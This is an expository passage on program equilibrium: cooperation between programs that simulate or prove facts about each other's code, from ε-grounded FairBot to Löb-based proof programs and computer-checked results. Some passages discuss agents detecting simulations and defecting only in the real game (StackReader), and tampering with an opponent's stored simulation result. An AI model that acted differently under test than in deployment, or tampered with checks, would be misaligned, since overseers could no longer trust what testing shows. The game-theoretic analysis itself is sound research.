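Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either doesn't learn about the simulation or can't react to it. This assumption matters even more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. If a defecting AI recognised simulations with probability $d$ and cooperated in them, Bobble would earn an average of $150{,}000d$ by defecting, even if Alice simulated every time. Once $d$ exceeds 1/6, that is more than the 25,000 Bobble would earn by cooperating. The threshold is low because a successful defection pays Bobble six times as much as cooperation.

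The paper proves that simulation helps both players in a class of "generalised trust games", provided it reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action first. The prisoner's dilemma isn't one of them. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player chooses the best reply to what the simulation shows, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always D, so the other player has no reason to cooperate. FairBot's simulations do provide a reason, because its player committed to copying the result when submitting the code.

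Simulation can also harm both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first person would protect their share with a four-letter password. Their partner could try to steal it, but would have one chance in 456,976 of guessing the password and would go to jail after a wrong guess. If the partner can cheaply simulate the first person's choice of password, theft becomes safe. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

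Kovařík and colleagues also point out that a simulation is useful only if the other party supplies the right code. That party might hand over fake source code or change the program afterwards. In the program game, the referee prevents this by running exactly the code that each program receives.

### Simulating both players together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that simulates both players together and shows the real players the result before they act. A single simulation doesn't help the players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the real players see a simulation, so they know that their game is real and defect, whatever the simulated players did.

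The device works if the simulated players have access to it too. It refuses each simulation with some probability, say 1%. When it refuses, the players at that level have to act immediately. The players one level up see what they did and then act, and so on until the real players see the whole list of results. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

A player who sees 50 nested simulations knows there are 50 levels below, but not how many are above. The player is real if the device ran exactly 50 simulations in total. With a 1% refusal probability, the chance of exactly 50 is $0.99^{50} \times 0.01$ and the chance of at least 50 is $0.99^{50}$, so a player who sees 50 has a 1% chance of being real. This chance is the same for any number of simulations the player sees, including zero.

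Suppose both players cooperate until they see a defection at any level below, and defect after that. A player who defects first gains 1 if the game is real. In a simulation, the defection makes everybody above defect too, which lowers the player's real payoff from 3 to 1. With a 1% refusal probability, the average change in payoff is $0.01 \times 1 - 0.99 \times 2 = -1.97$. Defecting first raises the average payoff only if the refusal probability is above 2/3, which is also the upper limit on ε for ε-grounded FairBot.

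A fixed limit on the number of simulations destroys this equilibrium. If the device never runs more than three, a player who sees three knows that the game is real and defects. A player who sees two then expects defection at the next level whatever happens, and defects too. The same reasoning applies to players who see one simulation or none, so everyone defects. Kovarik and colleagues prove that a device with such a limit is equivalent to a repeated game with a known maximum length, where cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails by the same backward reasoning.

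They also consider whether a simulation could deceive the players. They see no obstacle in principle if the player is an AI agent, because everything it perceives reaches it as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. Many simple programs already go through tests that they can't distinguish from normal use.

The difficulty probably depends on how much the agent interacts with the outside world. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity but worry that the other will give too little. They authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to 100,000 dollars for each of them. Each submits a program that reads the results of the nested simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the programs on her own computer and pays out what the top-level programs return. As long as her computer has no security flaws, the programs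 cannot tell which run is real. If the programs instead had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

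## Unconditional cooperators, drift and the cost of checking

The equilibrium between two ε-grounded FairBots has a weakness. Either player can submit CooperateBot instead and lose nothing, because CooperateBot also earns 3 against ε-grounded FairBot. But if both players do this, either of them could earn 4 by switching to DefectBot.

An equilibrium is strict if every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, and weak if some deviation leaves it unchanged. Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot form a weak equilibrium, while two copies of CliqueBot form a strict one, because a player who submits any text other than CliqueBot's, including CooperateBot's, earns at most 1 instead of 3.

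A robust program can't avoid such ties. If it cooperates fully with a rewritten copy of itself, the copy also earns 3, so switching to the copy doesn't lower a player's payoff. This tie is harmless because the copy still punishes defectors, but CooperateBot also ties and never punishes anyone.

### Drift

In a large population where programs meet in random pairs and those with higher payoffs become more common, every program earns 3 if the only types are CooperateBots and ε-grounded FairBots. Selection then favours neither type, so their shares can drift by chance.

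Let $x$ be the share of CooperateBots. A DefectBot that enters this population earns 4 against a CooperateBot and $1 + 3\varepsilon$ against a FairBot, which averages

$$4x + (1-x)(1+3\varepsilon) = 1 + 3\varepsilon + 3(1-\varepsilon)x.$$

This is more than 3 when

$$x > \frac{2-3\varepsilon}{3-3\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1, DefectBots can invade once about 63% of the population is CooperateBots. With ε = 0.5, a third is enough, because the FairBots cooperate unconditionally half the time.

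What happens next depends on how far the drift has gone. In replicator dynamics, a standard model, each program's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With ε = 0.1, a few DefectBots added to a population of 70% CooperateBots and 30% FairBots grow to about 5% of the population and then die out. They hurt CooperateBots more than FairBots, so the FairBots end up with almost half the population. But if only 2% of the population were FairBots at the start, the DefectBots take over completely.

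Frequent arrivals of DefectBots therefore protect the population by stopping the drift early, and long periods without them are more dangerous. Recovery from a takeover is also difficult, because FairBots lose a little to every DefectBot they meet. In a population of only these two programs, the FairBots' share grows only if it is above $\varepsilon/(2-2\varepsilon)$, or about 5.6% at ε = 0.1.

The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a population of tit-for-tat players in which unconditional cooperators spread by chance until unconditional defectors can exploit them. This is an indirect invasion, in which a mutant with no advantage of its own makes it possible for a mutant with an advantage to invade. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) defines a stability concept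 that rules out such invasions. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfies it if the game is likely enough to continue, and García and van Veelen conclude that populations should cycle between cooperation and defection.

This conclusion does not apply to CliqueBot, because programs can read each other's code, while players in a repeated game see only each other's moves. An unconditional cooperator makes the same moves against tit for tat as another tit-for-tat player would, so tit for tat cannot tell them apart. CliqueBot detects the different text and defects. Defecting against any program with different text makes CliqueBot fragile between strangers, but it also protects an established population of CliqueBots from drift.

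In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated replicator dynamics with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and proof-based FairBot. Every population that they started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In some, only proof-based FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. All three earn the same payoff against one another. In every fully cooperative equilibrium they found, each player submits proof-based FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

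These simulations show that cooperation can emerge from many starting points, but they don't test whether it survives drift. Replicator dynamics has no random changes, so once only the three cooperating programs are left, their shares stop changing.

### When checking has a price

If checking doesn't reduce a player's payoff, CooperateBot earns the same against ε-grounded FairBot as a copy of ε-grounded FairBot does. Now suppose a player loses a small amount $k$ whenever their program runs the opponent's. ε-grounded FairBot does this with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so it earns $3 - (1-\varepsilon)k$ against a copy of itself, while CooperateBot still earns 3 against it. CooperateBot is therefore a strictly better response, and mutual ε-grounded FairBot isn't an equilibrium for any positive $k$.

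Checking can still pay in a mixed population. If a share $d$ of the opponents are DefectBots and the rest are CooperateBots and FairBots, FairBot's average payoff minus CooperateBot's is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(d-k).$$

So checking is worthwhile only when the share of DefectBots is larger than the payoff a player loses by checking. If checks keep DefectBots rarer than that, players get a higher payoff by not checking.

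The three programs can coexist in equilibrium. At ε = 0.1 and $k$ = 0.01, each earns 2.97 in a mixture of 1% DefectBots, about 37% FairBots and about 62% CooperateBots. But this equilibrium is unstable under replicator dynamics, and almost any small disturbance grows until only DefectBots are left. A fourth program that defected against CooperateBots but reached mutual cooperation with FairBots could also invade the mixture, since it would earn about 3.6 before costs.

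*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) studies a similar cost in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its strategies are simple machines that move between internal states, and each state has a small cost. Tit for tat needs one state for cooperating and another for defecting, but two tit-for-tat players never reach the defecting state. A player can remove that state to avoid its cost, which turns tit for tat into unconditional cooperation.

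With these costs, a neutrally stable strategy (one that no rare mutant can outperform) must defect on its first move. Some of these strategies defect for a few rounds and then cooperate, so they use their defecting states in every match and can't drop them to reduce their costs. Unconditional defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy (one that does strictly better than any rare mutant). But when the costs were low, van Veelen and García's simulated populations moved through a range of cooperation levels. A tiny cost puts a mutant at only a tiny disadvantage, so the mutant can still spread by chance, and some sequences of these changes lead the population out of full defection.

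### Garrabrant's mixture of three programs

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant analysed modelling costs for proof-based programs. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. A program also loses $k$ for each level of modelling, roughly how deeply it nests proofs about proofs.

He starts with four programs. CooperateBot and DefectBot do no modelling. Proof-based FairBot has one level and cooperates with every program here except DefectBot. PrudentBot, which also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, has two levels. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits CooperateBot. The row player's payoffs are:

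| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Modelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $k$ |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $2k$ |

For small $k$, the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with one less level of modelling. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, which gets it with no modelling. DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and itself. The only equilibrium in which each player picks a single program is therefore the one where both pick DefectBot.

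Garrabrant had assumed that this would be the only equilibrium of any kind. But players can also randomise over which program to submit. Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot with probabilities $c$, $f$ and $p$, and never submits DefectBot. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{CooperateBot: } 2(1-p), \qquad \text{FairBot: } 2-k, \qquad \text{PrudentBot: } 2+c-2k.$$

A player who randomises over all three must earn the same from each. Setting the first two payoffs equal gives $p = k/2$, and setting the last two equal gives $c = k$. FairBot gets the remaining probability, $1 - 3k/2$. With $k = 0.02$, for example, players submit CooperateBot 2% of the time, PrudentBot 1% and FairBot 97%.

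Each player earns $2-k$ on average, the same as two FairBots would earn against each other. DefectBot would earn $1+2k$, which is lower when $k$ is below 1/3.

CooperateBot free-rides by leaving other programs to punish defectors, and FairBot free-rides by leaving others to punish CooperateBots. No further program is needed to punish FairBots, because what PrudentBot gains from CooperateBots offsets its extra level of modelling. That modelling lowers its payoff by $k$, but it earns an extra 1 from each CooperateBot, which it meets with probability $k$. CooperateBot saves $k$ compared with FairBot and loses the same amount on average to PrudentBots.

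Another equilibrium exists among these four programs when $k$ is below 1/4, in which players submit FairBot with probability $k$ and DefectBot otherwise, and earn only 1 on average.

Garrabrant also proved that no other program of this proof-based kind does better against the cooperative mixture. Such a program would need to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot using only one level of modelling, which he showed is impossible. He believed, but hadn't proved, that both players choosing DefectBot remains the only equilibrium without randomisation when players can choose any program of this kind.

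The cooperative mixture doesn't settle down in an evolving population. Garrabrant simulated populations of the four programs in which each program's growth depended on its share and its average payoff. A small disturbance to the mixture grew slowly, and the population spiralled outwards. For small $k$, almost every starting mixture led to a large cycle:

1. FairBots make up nearly the whole population for most of the time.
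2. CooperateBots slowly increase, because they don't pay for modelling.
3. PrudentBots spread by exploiting them.
4. Once CooperateBots are rare again, FairBots replace the PrudentBots, because they are cheaper.

DefectBots stay very rare throughout. PrudentBots usually exploit the CooperateBots before DefectBots do, because PrudentBot earns more than FairBot as soon as $c$ exceeds $k$, while DefectBot does so only when $c$ exceeds $(1-k)/2$. At $k$ = 0.02, these thresholds are 2% and 49%.

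In a second simulation, new players arrived one at a time and permanently adopted whichever program did best against the existing population. No newcomer chose DefectBot unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very rare at the start.

The equilibria can be checked with short calculations, but the only evidence for the cycles is simulation, and Garrabrant called the whole analysis a first draft that needed careful checking. In his model, a program that starts with a positive share never disappears completely, which helps PrudentBots. In a finite population, PrudentBots could die out during the long period when nearly every program is a FairBot. CooperateBots could then spread until there were enough of them for DefectBots to exploit.

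### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

PrudentBot's exploitation of CooperateBots keeps Garrabrant's populations cooperative. The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't exploit CooperateBots, which Filan calls "pretty sad" in the interview with Oesterheld. Filan points out that most things a program might meet aren't agents. A water bottle doesn't respond to how anyone treats it, so making concessions to it is a waste. Even in tournaments with real money at stake, some people submit bad programs, and a good program should exploit those programs.

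Oesterheld agrees about the rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, but not about a CooperateBot that a strategic player has submitted. That player may have drawn it at random from the series of programs described earlier, in which each program after CooperateBot tests the opponent against the one before it. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains if the player drew CooperateBot, but loses if the player drew the second program, which runs it against CooperateBot and copies its defection.

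Suppose the player draws CooperateBot with probability $p_0$ and the second program with probability $p_1$. With the usual payoffs, the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so exploitation pays only if

$$p_0 > 3p_1.$$

The same comparison applies at every later step of the series. If the series is infinite and the player draws step $n$ (counting CooperateBot as step 0) with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$, each step is $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as the one before. Defecting against any step is then better than cooperating only if $1 > 3(1-\varepsilon)$, which means $\varepsilon > 2/3$. This is the same bound as for ε-grounded FairBot, which in effect draws a step of the series while it runs.

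The second program in this series is TitForTatBot, from the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues. Three of their other programs exploit CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot defects against all three. Two of the three cooperate with TitForTatBot while it defects, so they get the worst payoff in the game.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which opponents a player expects. Oesterheld accepts that in an actual tournament players should mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. He guesses that perhaps 30% of entries fundamentally don't work, and that hardly anybody submits a program that checks how its opponent treats CooperateBot. If the organisers revealed who wrote each program, the decision to exploit a CooperateBot could depend on its author. Players should be suspicious of a CooperateBot from somebody who has published on program equilibrium, whereas one from a beginner is probably a mistake.

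Filan considers building this judgement into the program, which would run ε-grounded FairBot against opponents that look strategically designed and defect against the rest. But different programmers might write the check differently, and one of them might get it wrong. Two programs that would otherwise cooperate could then defect because one wrongly judged that the other was not strategically designed.

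### "Would you still cooperate if I defected?"

Ideally, a program would exploit only those opponents whose cooperation doesn't depend on its own. In a repeated game, a player can identify them by experiment. Oesterheld suggests playing tit for tat but defecting once, perhaps in round 20, to see whether the opponent reacts. A program in a one-shot game acts only once, so it has to work out what would happen if it defected.

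The obvious test is to run the opponent against DefectBot:

```
def TestingFairBot(opponent_source):
    if run(opponent_source, DefectBot_source) == C:
        return D
    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

This program exploits CooperateBot but does badly against itself. Because of its unconditional clause, a copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and is then misclassified as a CooperateBot. With ε = 0.1, each call in a chain of simulations has a 10% chance of ending the chain in defection because of this error and a 9% chance of ending it in unconditional cooperation. Each copy therefore cooperates only about 47% of the time. Running the test three times, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time, raises this to about 99%.

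Repetition doesn't fix the other problem, which is that the test checks how the opponent treats DefectBot in particular. An opponent that defects only against DefectBot's exact text would pass as a program that punishes defection, although it would cooperate with any other defector. Filan and Oesterheld make this objection to PrudentBot, which relies on the same comparison.

A program could instead run the opponent on an edited version of its own source that always returns D. But as with any stand-in, the opponent may treat the edited text differently for reasons unrelated to the defection, as CliqueBot would.

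Filan also considers using randomness. A program that sometimes defects by chance could estimate how often the opponent cooperates in those cases. This fails against ε-grounded FairBot, which responds to a separate simulation with its own random numbers. A chance defection in the actual game therefore doesn't affect FairBot's move, so FairBot appears not to react to defection. FairBot does react to a change in the program's *probability* of defecting, but changing that probability requires changing the source code.

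In special cases, a program could find where in memory its opponent stores the result of simulating it, and overwrite that result with D. Filan calls this very hacky and isn't convinced it's the right approach even when it works. It also requires the program to understand how its opponent's code works, which isn't normally necessary when simulating an opponent.

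## Proof search as another route to robust cooperation

A program that can analyse its opponent's code doesn't have to run that code or cooperate at random. Proof-based FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if there is none:

```
def ProofFairBot(opponent_source):
    if provable("opponent(ProofFairBot) == C"):
        return C
    return D
```

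Vladimir Slepnev described this program in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed the theory behind it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express statements about programs because a number can encode any text, including source code.

No opponent can exploit proof-based FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate. If the opponent randomises, the proof has to show that it always cooperates. An opponent therefore earns at most 3. This argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so it also covers the payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0, for which no value of ε worked.

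Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, though this result is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and neither has a clause that makes it cooperate unconditionally, so most people conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

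### Löb's theorem

Write $\Box P$ for the statement that PA has a proof of $P$. This is itself a statement of arithmetic, because numbers can encode proofs as well as programs. The notation $PA \vdash P$ also means that a proof of $P$ exists, but it is a claim that people make about PA from outside. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } PA \vdash P.$$

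In words, if PA can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. PA can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. This is surprising because the implication seems to express only that PA's proofs are reliable, so one might expect PA to prove it even when $P$ is false. When $P$ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

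The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself. It means "if this sentence is provable, then $P$", so PA proves that $\Psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\Psi \to P$. Suppose that PA also proves $\Box P \to P$. The argument, which PA can carry out itself, goes as follows:

1. If $\Psi$ is provable, then so is the equivalent statement $\Box\Psi \to P$. PA can also verify the proof of $\Psi$, so $\Box\Psi$ is provable too. Together these give a proof of $P$. Hence $\Box\Psi \to \Box P$.
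2. Combining this with $\Box P \to P$ gives $\Box\Psi \to P$.
3. The result of step 2 is equivalent to $\Psi$, so PA has now proved $\Psi$.
4. PA can verify that proof, which gives $\Box\Psi$. By step 2, $P$ follows.

### Why two copies cooperate

Let $A$ be the statement that Player 1's program cooperates, and $B$ the statement that Player 2's does. If both players submit proof-based FairBot, their code implies

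$$\Box B \to A \quad\text{and}\quad \Box A \to B.$$

Suppose PA has a proof that both programs cooperate. It then has a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$, so each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. In symbols,

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". PA can prove this implication because it follows directly from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove $A \wedge B$. The proofs that the two programs are looking for exist, and both programs cooperate.

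Mutual cooperation is a self-fulfilling prediction here because both programs act on a proof of it, while neither acts on a proof of mutual defection. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they search long enough, even though CUPOD looks more generous than proof-based FairBot. In self-play, the unconditional action determines the outcome for ε-grounded FairBot, whereas these proof-based programs take the action that requires a proof and never use their default.

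Critch and colleagues draw a practical lesson for institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a defection, so they may start to defect if they open their rules to each other. Before they do that, they should change their rules so that each cooperates once it has evidence that the other will.

The proof of mutual cooperation uses only the two implications, so the programs' texts don't have to match. The programs can be written in different languages and even use different systems of axioms, provided that both systems include enough shared mathematics for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one program has an axiom that PA is consistent, the other has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate. They also show that proof-based FairBot, unlike CliqueBot, treats two opponents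 alike whenever PA can prove that the opponents behave identically towards every program.

### Proofs of limited length

No algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA has a proof of it, so proof-based FairBot as written above isn't a real program. Critch's version, $\text{FairBot}_k$, checks only proofs of at most $k$ characters and defects if it finds none, so it always halts. When $k$ is very small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than $k$ characters.

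For this version, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write $\Box_n P$ for the statement that $P$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a length limit that grows faster than the logarithm of $k$. (This is enough for proof systems that can verify their own proofs efficiently.) If the system proves

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k) \quad \text{for all } k,$$

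then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that it proves $p(k)$ for all $k > \hat{k}$.

To apply the theorem, we take $p(k)$ to be "two copies of $\text{FairBot}_k$ cooperate" and $f(k) = k$. One general proof of fixed length then covers every $k$ above the threshold. Applying it to a particular $k$ mainly requires writing down $k$, which takes about $\log k$ characters. The proof the programs need therefore grows much more slowly than their limit, and fits within it for large enough $k$.

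Critch's result also covers programs that aren't copies of each other. He calls a program fair if a proof of the opponent's cooperation is enough to make it cooperate. The permitted proof length must increase with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a longer program takes more space. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their proof-length limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

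The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by finding the smallest $k$ at which two specific programs cooperate, using a simple proof system.

Finding the proof could also take far too long. With 100 possible characters, there are $10^{100}$ texts of just 50 characters. For this reason, Oesterheld's original paper argues that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that programs don't have to search in alphabetical order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on how both programs are written, so this shortcut works best when programmers follow a common standard.

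### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", looks for a proof of a weaker statement:

```
def CIMCIC(opponent_source):
    if provable("if CIMCIC(opponent) == C, then opponent(CIMCIC) == C"):
        return C
    return D
```

CIMCIC can't be exploited either. It cooperates only if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does. Against DefectBot, the implication is true only if CIMCIC defects. A proof of it would make CIMCIC cooperate, which would make the implication false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and CIMCIC defects.

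When CIMCIC meets an exact copy, the condition has the form "if X, then X", which is trivially provable. When it meets a differently written version of itself or proof-based FairBot, mutual cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, because a proof of mutual cooperation would also prove each program's condition and so make both programs cooperate.

The word "implies" can be misleading here, because in logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, DIMCID defects against every program. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, which would make the statement true because its first half would be false. By Löb's theorem,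 the statement is therefore provable.

### PrudentBot

Proof-based FairBot and CIMCIC both cooperate with CooperateBot, although they could earn 4 by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second condition to exploit such opponents:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if (provable_in_PA("opponent(PrudentBot) == C")
            and provable_in_PA_plus_1("opponent(DefectBot) == D")):
        return C
    return D
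```

CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system to prove, for example, that proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires showing that PA is consistent. PA can't do this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used only PA, it would defect against proof-based FairBot and against its own copies.

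Once PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, only the first condition remains, and the argument from Löb's theorem works as before. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with proof-based FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues show that a proof-based program can't get this combination of results by checking only how the opponent treats it. Against both CooperateBot and proof-based FairBot, such a program would find the same thing, a proof that the opponent cooperates, so it would have to treat them alike. ε-grounded FairBot has the same limitation.

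PrudentBot still isn't the best program against every opponent. One of Barasz and colleagues' examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Proving compared with running

Here are the payoffs of proof-based FairBot and of ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, each followed by the opponent's payoff:

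| Opponent | Proof-based FairBot, opponent | ε-grounded FairBot, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| Program that cooperates 95% of the time | 3.85, 0.05 | 2.895, 2.915 |
| Naive FairBot in code too complicated for the proof search | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Proof-based FairBot does better against DefectBot, but a programmer can make that advantage as small as they like by reducing ε. The difference is bigger in the last row, where proof-based FairBot finds no proof and defects. The opponent simulates it and copies the defection, so both players miss out on mutual cooperation.

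For any deterministic program that halts, there is a proof of its output, because a complete record of the computation is a proof. But the record grows with the program's running time and soon exceeds any practical limit. A simulation gets the same answer by running the program once. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in proof-based FairBot's strictness, since it rewards programmers for writing code that others can verify. This incentive doesn't help if the opponent's programmer can't simplify the code.

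Proof-based FairBot also treats an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time as a defector. It earns more than ε-grounded FairBot in that match, but only by defecting against a program that nearly always cooperates. Critch and colleagues describe a more tolerant version, which cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. Two copies with $q = 0.95$ both cooperate in at least 90% of matches. This version never cooperates with an opponent just below the threshold, whereas ε-grounded FairBot responds in proportion to how often its opponent cooperates.

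Proof search has an advantage over simulation against programs such as StackReader, which can tell a simulation from the real game. Proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates in the real game. StackReader defects there, so it gains nothing by cooperating in a simulation. However, the proof system must correctly describe the referee's computer, including anything a program can find out about its caller.

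Proof-based FairBot also doesn't start a chain of simulations. When ε is 0.1, an opponent that runs ε-grounded FairBot twice to compare the answers usually causes an endless computation. The same opponent can run $\text{FairBot}_k$ any number of times, because each run halts. If the opponent cooperates whenever both runs return C, Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation. According to Levine, supporters of simulation nevertheless consider simulation more robust and less mind-bending than proof search.

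### Matches between the two kinds of program

One player may submit a simulating program and the other a proof-based one, so each type of program needs to cooperate with the other type as well as with its own. Oesterheld proved in the 2022 note that the two types do cooperate with each other, mostly without accounting for limits on proof length.

Take ε-grounded FairBot against proof-based FairBot, and let $P$ be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates.

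1. If $P$ is provable, proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates unconditionally or copies a C.

Together these steps give $\Box P \to P$. Both steps can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves $P$. Proof-based FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates. The chain of simulations has at most two calls, because proof-based FairBot doesn't run its opponent. The second call may still be slow, since it includes a complete proof search.

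To cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot will too. This follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, for the reason given in step 2, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot copies it.

The original PrudentBot would defect, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes PrudentBot's second condition. The new version, $PB_\theta$, requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$. For ε-grounded FairBot that probability is exactly $1 - \varepsilon$, so it meets the condition if and only if

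$$\theta \leq 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The proof only requires counting cases. If ε is 1/8, for example, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally when its first three random bits are all 0. For the other seven combinations of bits, it runs DefectBot and copies its D, so it defects with probability 7/8. Once ε-grounded FairBot meets the second condition, the rest of the argument is the same as for proof-based FairBot, and both programs cooperate.

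If ε is larger than $1 - \theta$, PrudentBot defects, and the payoffs are the same as in a match with DefectBot. With θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.7 and PrudentBot earns 1.9, instead of 3 each. So a player who chooses a large ε loses more than the usual amount to defectors, because PrudentBot, which would otherwise have cooperated, now defects too. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 defects even when ε is only 0.1. But its programmer has little reason to set θ so high, since any θ above 0 is enough to exploit CooperateBot.

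According to the note's proposition about PrudentBot, PrudentBot defects in the boundary case where θ equals $1 - \varepsilon$, but according to the proof and the note's main theorem, the two programs cooperate. The proof is right, because the condition requires a probability of *at least* θ.

The main theorem combines these results with earlier ones. If $0 < \varepsilon \le 2/3$ and $\theta \le 1 - \varepsilon$, then any two of proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC, $PB_\theta$ and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. Players who want robust cooperation can therefore each choose any of these four programs without agreeing in advance on which one to use.

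### Results checked by computer

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the theory for proofs of limited length, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Critch's theorem relies on an assumption about how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it from within. Duclaux and colleagues proved a sufficient bound on this increase for a specific system based on PA.

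They also settled the outcome of a match that Critch and colleagues had left open, between proof-based FairBot and CUPOD, which they call DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program's code is the other's with C and D swapped. Critch and colleagues suspected that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. They couldn't appeal to symmetry, because swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

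Duclaux and colleagues solved this by using a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping C and D throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Making the same swap in a match between FairBot and CUPOD turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

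FairBot can't prove within the limit that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD can't prove that FairBot defects. Both programs therefore fall back on their defaults: FairBot defects and earns 4, while CUPOD cooperates and earns 0.

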